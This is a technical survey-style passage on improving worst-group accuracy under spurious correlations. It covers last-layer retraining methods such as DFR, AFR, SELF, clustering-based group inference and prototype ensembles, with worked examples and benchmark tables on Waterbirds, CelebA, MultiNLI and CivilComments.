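Averaged over the four datasets, the class-balanced last layer reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing. But the results vary a lot between datasets, and Bayes' rule explains most of the variation. Changing the class proportions multiplies the odds of a class by the same factor for every input. In a logistic regression that fits the data well, this changes only the intercept, not the weight of the spurious feature.

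In CelebA, faces without blond hair outnumber those with it by 5.7 to 1, so balancing the classes multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7. The probability of blond hair given gender alone rises from 24% to 65% for women and from 2% to 11% for men. Being male still lowers the odds of "blond" by the same factor, but a blond man's starting odds are now higher, so his visible hair colour more often decides the prediction. In CivilComments, the shortcut is weak and the classes are very unequal, so moving the intercept is nearly enough. MultiNLI already has equal classes, so balancing them changes nothing.

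The Waterbirds result is little evidence on whether retraining works without group labels. Each class in the validation set is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of worst-group examples in the held-out set. Their DFR set for CelebA had 92 images from each group. In one variation, they kept only a quarter of the blond men, 23 images, and increased the number of blond women to 161. Averaged over the four datasets, using a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total gain over standard training, so a held-out set can be useful even when it is far from balanced.

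LaBonte and colleagues then asked how best to use a fixed training set. They trained the whole network on a random 95% of the data and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This beat class-balanced training on all the data by up to 17 percentage points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but did worse on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" because it required no additional data or labels, but they could not explain it, since the two parts had the same group imbalance.

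### Weighting examples by the network's mistakes

A network that relies on the background does worse on held-out birds with misleading backgrounds. If it gives the correct class a low probability, the example may therefore belong to a minority group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, built a method on this idea, automatic feature reweighting (AFR):

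1. Split the training set at random and train the whole network on 80% of it in the standard way.
2. For each example $i$ in the other 20%, record the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network gives to the correct class $y_i$.
3. Compute a weight for each of these examples,

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j}\beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}} .$$

4. Refit the last layer on the 20%, multiplying each example's loss by its weight. A penalty on the squared distance from the original last layer limits how far the new one can move.

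Here $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples of class $y$, which balances the classes. The number $\gamma\ge 0$ sets how strongly AFR upweights poorly predicted examples. With $\gamma=0$, only the class balancing remains.

The earlier example with a bird feature and a background feature shows the effect. Its original classifier has weights of 2.20 and 2.94 and gets every minority example wrong. With $\gamma=4$ and equal classes, the 1,000 examples receive these weights:

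| Bird feature | Background | Examples | $\hat p$ | $e^{-4\hat p}$ | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with label | agrees | 855 | 0.994 | 0.019 | 40% |
| agrees with label | disagrees | 45 | 0.321 | 0.276 | 31% |
| disagrees with label | agrees | 95 | 0.679 | 0.066 | 16% |
| disagrees with label | disagrees | 5 | 0.006 | 0.977 | 12% |

The minority groups made up 5% of the examples but now have 44% of the weight. Without a penalty, logistic regression on the weighted examples gives the bird feature a coefficient of 0.93 and the background feature 0.25. The new classifier's prediction matches the bird feature whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy is 90% in every group.

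If $\gamma$ is below about 2.1 here, the classifier still relies on the background. If it is above about 5.2, the five examples in the bottom row outweigh the 855 in the top row, and the classifier predicts the wrong class whenever both features agree. Real networks seem less sensitive to $\gamma$. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues improved on standard training with every $\gamma$ they tried between 0 and 30. At $\gamma=4.4$, the weights were roughly balanced, with the four groups having 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total.

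Qiu and colleagues compared AFR with published figures for standard training and for the original DFR:

| Dataset | Standard training | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |

AFR came within three points of DFR on three datasets. AFR's Waterbirds result is better than it looks, because it refitted the last layer on a fifth of the skewed training set, while DFR used the validation set, which is much better balanced.

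On CelebA, AFR fell six points short because no value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups. AFR gives more weight to blond men, who have the lowest accuracy, but also to the group with the second-lowest accuracy, which is 14 times as large. A small $\gamma$ gives blond men too little weight, while a large $\gamma$ gives the bigger group so much that accuracy falls in other groups. Group-balanced weights on the same held-out examples gave up to 86%.

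Qiu and colleagues checked whether a better formula could solve this. They trained a small neural network to produce the weights that best balance the groups, given only the original network's predictions and the class labels. It could not balance the groups in CelebA either, so these inputs probably lacked the necessary information.

AFR still needs some group labels, because Qiu and colleagues chose $\gamma$ and the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full gain with group labels for about five validation images, while DFR fitted on the same five did worse than standard training. On CelebA, DFR outperformed AFR once more labels were available. *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations* (2025) removes this last use of group labels. Its method also picks held-out examples by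 their loss, but chooses the settings by the lowest accuracy over subsets that an algorithm infers from the data.

### Selecting examples on which two models disagree

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which LaBonte and colleagues introduced to close the gap to DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI, does not even need class labels for most of the held-out set. It compares the fully trained network with a copy saved early in training:

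1. Run both networks on every held-out example and measure how much their class probabilities differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.
2. Select the $n$ examples with the largest difference and ask a person for their class labels.
3. Continue training the last layer on these examples with balanced classes, starting from its original weights.

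Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, including those that fit the majority groups, so the two versions should differ most on minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model. On the benchmarks, they found that the worst groups made up a larger share of the selected examples than of the whole held-out set.

They compared this selection rule with picking the examples with the highest loss, which requires class labels for the whole held-out set, and with picking examples at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs.

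| How SELF selects examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (4 groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| Highest loss | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
| Disagreement with early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| DFR, for comparison | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

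Selection by disagreement came within about three points of DFR on every dataset and used less than 3% of the held-out class labels, sometimes only 20 labels. Like AFR, it needed a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

The random baseline weakens the case for selecting by disagreement. On CelebA, random selection averaged 80.2%, well above the 73.7% from class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, and on CivilComments it did slightly better than disagreement. Much of SELF's gain on these datasets may therefore come from gently adjusting the original last layer on a small class-balanced sample. Disagreement beat random selection by more than five points only on MultiNLI, where the random runs varied by four points.

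Selecting the examples with the highest loss failed on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that these examples are often too hard or too noisy to learn from without changing the features. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the selected examples was sometimes 0% even after training the last layer on them, although worst-group accuracy on the test set still rose.

### Why retraining helps: a failed explanation

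In December 2025, Hill and colleagues asked why a new last layer should help if the held-out set is as skewed as the training set. The "free lunch" paper, which two of them co-wrote, had left this question open.

Their initial hypothesis was based partly on neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of all training examples in a class move towards the class mean late in training. Majority groups dominate that mean, so a last layer fitted to collapsed features could ignore how minority examples differ. The features of held-out examples would not collapse, because the backbone was not trained on them.

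The other effect comes from gradient descent on the logistic loss without a penalty. When a linear classifier can get every example right, this training slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, this classifier also has the best possible worst-group accuracy, so retraining on uncollapsed features might lead to a fairer boundary even without balanced groups.

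To test for collapse, Hill and colleagues computed

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The value approaches zero as the variation within classes vanishes relative to the distance between them. For a ResNet-50, the two matrices would have taken up 150 gibibytes of memory. Hill and colleagues instead used the fact that, for a random vector $z$ with independent standard normal entries, the average of $z^\top M z$ equals the trace of $M$. They could estimate the trace from a few random vectors, without storing any matrix, in about 2.3 mebibytes.

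They found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four benchmarks. After an early drop, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. The values of $\mathcal{NC}_1$ on training and held-out examples differed by less than a factor of ten.

This test may not have measured collapse in the vectors that reach the last layer. For images, the feature vectors had 100,352 entries, which matches 2,048 features at each of 49 positions, so Hill and colleagues seem to have measured collapse before the network averages over positions. The averaged vectors could vary less.

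The tests of the margin don't depend on this. Hill and colleagues compared the retrained last layer with the maximum-margin classifier on the same held-out features. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the two still pointed in clearly different directions. A larger margin for a group also didn't reliably go with higher test accuracy for it. The correlations were about 0.3 on Waterbirds, about 0.5 on CelebA, close to zero on CivilComments and between 0.2 and 0.5 on MultiNLI. Given these results, Hill and colleagues rejected their hypothesis about the margin.

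### Group balance explains most of the gain

The simpler explanation is that retraining helps when the new last layer is trained on better balanced groups than the original one was. To test this, Hill and colleagues varied the group ratio (minority to majority examples) from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. They compared retraining with standard training of a network on both sets together, so retraining had no advantage in data.

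Retraining the last layer brought no significant gain when the held-out set had the same group ratio as the training set. It raised worst-group accuracy when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set and lowered it when the held-out set was worse balanced. The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50.

Worst-group accuracy after retraining also correlated closely with worst-group accuracy after standard training when Hill and colleagues controlled for group ratio and amount of data. They computed a correlation for each of five held-out ratios. The average was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. With so few ratios, each correlation is based on little data, and one of the five on CelebA was 0.35. The comparison at equal ratios is stronger evidence, because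 the gain disappears when the proposed cause is directly removed.

The two-feature example behaves the same way. Its background weight is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is how often the background agrees with the class in the data used for the fit, so a held-out set with the same $q$ gives the same weight. This is compatible with the earlier finding that balanced held-out examples work better than balanced training examples. Held-out examples let the balancing take full effect, but they don't correct the shortcut by themselves.

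Hill and colleagues then tested retraining on the benchmarks in their natural proportions. They held out a fifth of the training set for Waterbirds and half of the validation set for each of the other three datasets. On all four, retraining without class balancing either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the result from standard training.

The gain from retraining the last layer had different sources on different datasets. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by sampling the rarer class more often, both when training the whole network and when refitting the last layer. Hill and colleagues point out that such sampling can damage the whole network, so the baseline was unusually low. Retraining the last layer mostly repaired that damage. On Waterbirds, the gain came from refitting the last layer on the better balanced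 validation set.

The same explanation applies to AFR and SELF, which shift the held-out set towards group balance without group labels, AFR by weighting examples and SELF by selecting them. Hill and colleagues call this implicit group-balancing.

Some results remain unexplained. LaBonte and colleagues also reported a gain on Waterbirds when both parts came from the training set, so the validation set cannot explain it. Hill and colleagues found that retraining beat every whole network by at least one standard deviation in three combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments. They suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter too. They also leave open exactly how a better group ratio changes the weights of core and spurious features in a real network.

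### How to balance unequal classes

Class imbalance affects the result because the usual corrections have different side effects. One can discard examples of the larger class (subsampling), draw the smaller class more often (upsampling) or multiply its loss (upweighting).

Subsampling to balance the classes can remove needed examples from rare groups. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Randomly cutting the landbirds to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA, by contrast, the rarest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so subsampling by class keeps all of them.

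Upsampling and upweighting keep every example but can damage the whole network on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer with class balancing can undo this damage. Hill and colleagues found that it recovered the worst-group accuracy of the best class-balanced network even when they had trained the backbone with a poor balancing method. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, combines subsampling with limited resampling and reports that this consistently improves worst-group accuracy.

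The outcome of last-layer retraining also depends on $\delta=d/n$, the ratio of the number of features $d$ to the number of held-out examples $n$. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) analyses retraining in terms of this ratio and cites earlier work showing that when $\delta>1$, loss weights have no effect on the final classifier, while subsampling still helps. With so many features, gradient descent without a penalty usually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how their losses are weighted. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes some examples.

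This result describes the end point of training without a penalty, and practical methods usually stop short of it. On Waterbirds, AFR uses 2,048 features and only about 959 held-out images, yet its weights clearly work, probably because it stops training early and penalizes distance from the original last layer.

Stromberg and colleagues' own analysis covers $\delta<1$, where there are more examples than features. They assume two classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread, and they use squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rarer class and $\pi_-$ that of the other. The usual choice is to multiply the rarer class's loss by $\pi_-/\pi_+$. The weight that equalises the two error rates is larger:

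$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},\qquad \delta<2\pi_+ .$$

For example, if the rarer class makes up 20% of the examples and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 but the corrected weight is 7. With class means four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error rate of 5.5% in both classes with the corrected weight and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it discards 60% of the examples. Weighting's advantage over subsampling disappears as the number of examples per feature grows. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, no weight can equalise the errors.

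Choosing between the two regimes is harder with real features. Stromberg and colleagues found that three directions captured 99% of the variance in a ResNet-34's features for straight hair in CelebA, so they used $d=3$ instead of the full feature count. Using this value with 20 held-out images, the corrected weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual weight.

Stromberg and colleagues' theory covers unequal classes but does not settle how to handle unequal groups. Hill and colleagues found that subsampling beat weighting when they balanced the groups in CelebA, even though their held-out set had nearly five images per feature. They used the usual weights, and blond men made up less than 1% of the set, a far smaller share than the rare classes in Stromberg and colleagues' experiments.

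### Finding the shortcut automatically

If better group balance drives the gain, the remaining problem is identifying which examples to balance. One approach is to infer groups by clustering the frozen features. Two other recent methods look for the shortcut itself, either in the frozen features or in the model's input text.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from examples of different classes that the network assigns to the same class. If the network calls both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two images may share a feature, such as water, that drives the prediction. The method works in three steps:

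1. From a held-out set, take examples with high and low loss in each class, and keep those on which the network is most confident.
2. Learn a small number of directions in feature space. When the method keeps only the part of a feature vector that lies along these directions, the original last layer should still make the same prediction, right or wrong.
3. Refit the last layer so that its loss is low on the full feature vectors and high on the part that lies along these directions.

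Zheng and colleagues used no group labels, even to choose settings. They picked the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing class. They gave the competing methods the same half of the validation set. Their "DFR" baseline used class labels instead of group labels, so it is class-balanced retraining.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
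| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| New last layer, class labels only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| AFR | 88.7% | 77.8% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe's biggest gain over class-balanced retraining was 11 points, on CelebA, but its 83.4% there is still about five points below the original DFR with group labels. On MultiNLI, AFR did not improve on standard training in this study, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported a gain of more than five points. Part of the reason may be that AFR's settings were no longer chosen using group labels, though the two studies also used different held-out data.

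ShortcutProbe assumes that confident mistakes reveal the shortcut, so the held-out set must contain enough examples that the network misclassifies because of the shortcut. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training set instead, they saw little improvement, because the network already classified nearly all of it correctly. The method also assumes that whatever two classes share in these mistakes is irrelevant to the label, which can be false when images are ambiguous or mislabeled. An ablation on a chest X-ray dataset raises further doubt about what the learned directions represent, because even random directions gave better worst-group accuracy than omitting the third step's penalty, though learned directions did better still.

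Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe shortcuts in text as short programs that a person can read. A language model looks at 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes rules that are true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation. The method then filters the rules:

1. Keep only rules that go with a class more often than chance would explain, and repeat the test on separate data.
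2. Check whether the trained classifier predicts that class too often when the rule is true but the label is different.
3. Have a language model edit texts so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. Keep the rule if the classifier's probability for the associated class drops.

The surviving rules serve as group labels. For each rule, Ravuru and Srivastava form a group for every combination of class and rule value, subsample the groups to equal size, and pool the subsamples from all rules. They then fit logistic regression on the frozen features, as in DFR.

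On the 16-group version of CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The original DFR with hand-made group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. The rules recovered six of the eight annotated identities and missed "male" and "female". Rules based on the ten single words most associated with a class recovered none of the eight, and after the same statistical filter they gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%.

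The match with hand-made labels is encouraging, but the two results come from different methods. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their rules to the training set, where Kirichenko and colleagues had reached only 58.0% with hand-made labels, so something besides the quality of the groups probably contributed to the newer result.

On MultiNLI, the method rediscovered two known shortcuts, negation and word overlap between the sentences, and the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten proposed rules. But refitting BERT's last layer lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava gained 12.6 points on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading, only by training the whole network with a different method. They suggest that reweighting frozen features cannot separate sentence patterns that are spread across three classes.

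UNMASK assumes that a language model will propose the shortcut and that a rule on the text can express it. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes shortcuts such as topic and style. The third filter also assumes that an edit changes nothing relevant besides the shortcut being tested. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. But the edits often removed several shortcuts at once, so the drop in probability can overstate the effect of any single rule.

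## Finding hidden groups with k-means and choosing the number of clusters

If better group balance is the main reason why last-layer retraining works, then even a rough guess at the groups should capture part of the gain. K-means can supply such a guess. A network that uses the background gives birds on water and birds on land different feature vectors, so the two backgrounds may form separate clusters within each class. The simplest way to use them has three steps:

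1. Run k-means on the frozen features of each class and treat the clusters as groups.
2. Draw the same number of examples from every cluster.
3. Fit logistic regression on this sample, as in deep feature reweighting.

Finding hidden groups with k-means requires class labels but no group labels, and the user doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. However, the user must choose $k$, the number of clusters, and a poor choice can leave the data as skewed as before.

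### Why too few or too many clusters fail

Suppose one class has 1,000 examples and a single feature records the background. The 950 majority examples are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the 50 minority examples are all at 6. K-means with $k=2$ doesn't find these two groups, even though anyone would see them in a plot.

Points that lie evenly on an interval of length $L$ have variance $L^2/12$. Giving the minority its own cluster therefore costs, in squared distance,

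$$950\cdot\frac{4^2}{12}\approx 1{,}267 .$$

The minority adds nothing to this sum because its points coincide. The alternative is to cut the majority in half at 2 and put the minority in the same cluster as the upper half, whose mean is 3. This costs

$$2\cdot 475\cdot\frac{2^2}{12}+\frac{475\cdot 50}{475+50}\,(6-3)^2\approx 317+407=724 .$$

The best boundary is a little further right, at about 2.3, and lowers the total squared distance to the cluster centers to 699. Splitting the large, spread-out majority reduces this total more than separating the small minority, so k-means puts the minority in a cluster with part of the majority. If the minority lay at 8 instead of 6, isolating it would give the lowest total even with two clusters. With $k=3$, k-means isolates the minority and also splits the majority in half, for a total of about 317.

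Suppose the other class mirrors this one, the background is again a yes-or-no feature, and the classifier also uses the bird feature from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20. If the minority has one cluster to itself, it makes up $1/k$ of a sample with equal draws from each cluster. The background then agrees with the class in a share $1-1/k$ of the sample, so the background's weight is $\ln(k-1)$.

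| $k$ | Cheapest clustering | Squared distance | Minority share of the sample | Background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | minority joins the upper part of the majority | 699 | 5.5% | 2.84 |
| 3 | minority alone, majority in 2 parts | 317 | 33% | 0.69 |
| 5 | minority alone, majority in 4 parts | 79 | 20% | 1.39 |
| 10 | minority alone, majority in 9 parts | 16 | 10% | 2.20 |
| 20 | minority alone, majority in 19 parts | 4 | 5% | 2.94 |

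From $k=3$ to $k=9$, the classifier gives the bird more weight than the background, and accuracy is 90% in every group. At $k=10$ the two weights are equal, and beyond that the classifier again relies more on the background. At $k=20$ each majority cluster has 50 examples, as many as the minority cluster, so the balanced sample is the same as the original data.

Too many clusters can therefore undo the balancing even if each cluster contains only one group. In real features, the minority group has some spread and would eventually split too, so its share would fall more slowly.

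### GEORGE and its imprecise clusters

Using clusters as stand-ins for groups goes back to GEORGE, a 2020 method. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, the 2022 revision of the GEORGE paper, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues train a network in the standard way, cluster its features within each class, and then train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. GEORGE therefore retrains the features instead of keeping them frozen, but its clustering stage doesn't depend on the training that follows.

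Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures (which describe each cluster by a normal distribution). They saw in plots that both methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, as in the worked example. They used Gaussian mixtures for most experiments and k-means only on the features of BiT, a network that others had pretrained on a very large image collection.

They also compressed the features of their own networks before clustering. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they kept one number per example, its position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Clustering this number does little more than pick out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly got wrong.

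The resulting clusters were far from pure. The table shows the cluster that best matched each minority group. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the cluster contains. Every run produced a cluster with at least the precision and recall shown.

| Minority group | Features | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
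| Waterbirds on land | own network | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | own network | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | own network | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men | BiT | 6% | 93% | 68% |

Four out of five images in the "waterbirds on land" cluster actually showed waterbirds on water. Even so, drawing equally from this cluster and the rest of the class would raise the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 10%. A cluster made up mostly of the wrong group can therefore still improve the balance, though 10% is far from an even split.

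GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered CelebA using BiT features, worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% they got with true group labels. The low CelebA result was therefore due to poor clusters, not the training that followed. But BiT features gave worse results than the network's own features on the other three datasets, so neither set of features works best on every dataset.

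### Clustering only the images the network is unsure about

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, stay closer to the simple recipe, because they cluster frozen features and then refit only the last layer. Their method, MID, first discards most of the data. For CelebA it works as follows:

1. For each class, keep the 2,000 training images whose class score is closest to zero. Some images qualify for both classes, so this leaves 3,839 of 162,770.
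2. Ask BLIP, a vision-language model, whether the person in each image is blond, and drop the images where its answer contradicts the label. This leaves 2,160.
3. Run k-means on the frozen features of these images, starting with $k=2$ and adding clusters until a person who looks at 50 images from each cluster sees a pattern.
4. Decide for each cluster whether the network has a good excuse for being unsure. Use only the clusters without one for retraining.
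5. Refit the last layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, averaging over ten random subsets as in the original DFR.

A pattern appeared at $k=3$. One cluster contained unusual images, such as those with strange lighting, and another contained women with hair between blond and brown. The third contained clearly blond people with short hair or a large chin, including many of the blond men. O'Mahony and colleagues saw no good reason for the network to have difficulty with these people and kept this cluster. With $k=4$, the cluster of unusual images roughly split in two and little else changed.

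The first step matters because it removes most of the majority. In the worked example, suppose we discard all majority points below 3, leaving about 238 between 3 and 4, along with the 50 minority points at 6. With $k=2$, isolating the minority now gives a sum of squared distances of about 20, compared with 183 for cutting the majority in half, so two clusters are enough. On CelebA, O'Mahony and colleagues found no cluster that revealed the shortcut when they clustered the whole training set without the first step. Those clusters mostly reflected hair colour and length.

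MID raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9% on CelebA and from 98.1% to 97.3% on Waterbirds. MID's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was also higher than the 80.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained by fitting a last layer on a training subset balanced using true group labels.

It is hard to tell how much the clusters contributed to this. According to the main text, the final fit uses a selected part of the training set, but according to the appendix, it uses "the available validation data" together with random training images. If this means the official validation set, in which backgrounds are evenly split, the Waterbirds result is weak evidence that the clusters helped. The CelebA result is more convincing, since LaBonte and colleagues got only 73.7% on CelebA with class-balanced retraining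 on validation data.

The second and fourth steps also rely on outside judgement. If BLIP associates blond hair with women, its output will conflict with the labels of some blond men, and the second step will remove images that the method needs. Someone also has to recognise which cluster reflects a shortcut. O'Mahony and colleagues report that retraining on the cluster of women with in-between hair colours did not help.

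### Balanced samples from eight clusters

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, automate the choice of examples. Their method, PRUSC, clusters both classes together, so a cluster can reveal a shortcut by containing a few examples of the "wrong" class:

1. Run k-means with $k=8$ on the frozen features of the whole training set.
2. Count a cluster as belonging to a class if at least 90% of its examples have that label. Count all other clusters as mixed.
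3. Collect the hard cases, which are examples in a cluster that belongs to another class. A blond man in a cluster of dark-haired men is one.
4. For each class, take all its hard cases, then fill up the sample with equal draws from the clusters that belong to this class and from the mixed clusters. Both classes get the same number of examples, and the whole sample is about a tenth of the training set.

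PRUSC then keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a mask that switches off about half of them. This training uses a contrastive loss to move examples of the same class but different clusters together and examples from the same cluster apart. Afterwards, Le and colleagues fine-tune the remaining weights on the balanced sample for a few epochs. Even before fine-tuning, the mask changes the representation, so PRUSC does not keep the features frozen.

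Le and colleagues also refitted only the last layer on the same cluster-based sample, which is the closest available test of the simple recipe. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy for a ResNet-50. ISIC is a set of photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. The test images of malignant lesions with patches are artificial, as are those DFR used for retraining.

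| Method | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 49.7% / 90.1% | 34.4% / 86.9% | 74.9% / 91.5% |
| New last layer, cluster-based sample | 67.7% / 84.9% | 48.8% / 74.1% | 75.5% / 91.0% |
| PRUSC | 89.7% / 91.0% | 75.1% / 86.1% | 82.5% / 89.4% |
| DFR, with group labels | 88.3% / 91.3% | 77.7% / 87.4% | 91.5% / 93.7% |

The new last layer gained 18 points on CelebA and 14 on ISIC but less than one on Waterbirds, and it lowered average accuracy considerably on ISIC. PRUSC did much better on all three datasets with the same sample. In a separate CelebA experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-18, the gap was narrower, with the new last layer reaching 79.5% and PRUSC 89.6%. Fine-tuning the whole ResNet-18 on the sample, without a mask, gave 78.9%, so changing more weights does not by itself explain PRUSC's advantage. The contrastive loss was essential, since a mask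 trained without it gave only 41.8%.

Reusing the backbone's training set probably explains part of the last layer's shortfall, since it lowered Kirichenko and colleagues' result on CelebA by nearly eight points. But on Waterbirds they still reached 90.2% with reused training data and true group labels, far above the 75.5% here, so the clusters seem to be the main problem on that dataset.

Le and colleagues varied the number of clusters on CelebA, with five runs for each value. With fewer than 8 clusters, PRUSC's worst-group accuracy was unstable and generally low. With 8 or more it was fairly stable. They attribute this to the purity of the clusters, meaning the share of examples that match the most common class, or the most common gender, in their cluster:

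| $k$ | Purity for hair colour | Purity for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 16 | 97.0% | 97.8% |

These numbers show that a network trained only to recognise blond hair also separates men from women quite cleanly. They are less convincing as an explanation for the instability, because purity rises by only about a point between 4 and 8 clusters. Purity is also an average over all examples, of which blond men make up less than 1%. A cluster containing all the blond women and all the blond men would still be 94% pure for gender, even though it would not separate the two groups.

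The sampling rule may explain why extra clusters did no harm. PRUSC takes every hard case before it draws other examples, so splitting the majority into more clusters doesn't dilute the hard cases. But in the simple recipe, each extra majority cluster reduces the minority's share.

Because the clusters aren't tied to any particular shortcut, the same run can address several. Le and colleagues checked six attributes in CelebA, including gender, beards, make-up and age. Compared with standard training, PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy for five of them. With groups formed by beard, for instance, it rose from 42.3% to 89.6%. For age, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

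### Several prototypes per class

A prototype classifier also represents a class by points in feature space, but it learns these points from the class labels instead of from distances alone. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, replace the last layer with 15 such classifiers and leave the backbone fixed. Classifier $j$ has one prototype $p_j^{(c)}$ for each class $c$ and gives class $y$ the probability

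$$P_j(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-D(\phi(x),\,p_j^{(y)})}}{\sum_{c}e^{-D(\phi(x),\,p_j^{(c)})}},$$

where $D$ is a scaled distance between the two vectors after both have been shrunk or stretched to length one. The final prediction averages the 15 probabilities.

If all 15 classifiers learned the same prototypes, averaging them would be no better than using one. To and colleagues therefore train them one after another, each on a different random, class-balanced part of the validation set, and penalize new prototypes that point in a similar direction to earlier ones of the same class. They hope that different prototypes will represent different hidden groups. On Waterbirds, the images closest to each prototype shared themes such as habitat or pose, but this check was informal and relied on ChatGPT's descriptions of the images.

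The table shows worst-group accuracy without group labels in the data for the new classifiers. All three methods use the same backbones.

| Dataset | Standard training | New linear last layer | 15 prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% |

When To and colleagues trained the backbones for longer and with stronger image augmentation, the prototypes reached 94.1% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. But on CivilComments, they scored half a point below standard training.

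The number of prototypes plays a similar role to the number of clusters, but To and colleagues found that setting it too high did not reduce worst-group accuracy. Averaged over four datasets, this accuracy was 2.4% higher with 5 prototypes per class than with one, 3.3% higher with 10, and 3.7% higher with 15, 25 or 40. These gains are relative, so a 3.7% gain would raise a score of 80% to about 83%. Extra prototypes repeat earlier ones, and since each classifier trains on its own class-balanced sample, adding more doesn't change the balance of the data.

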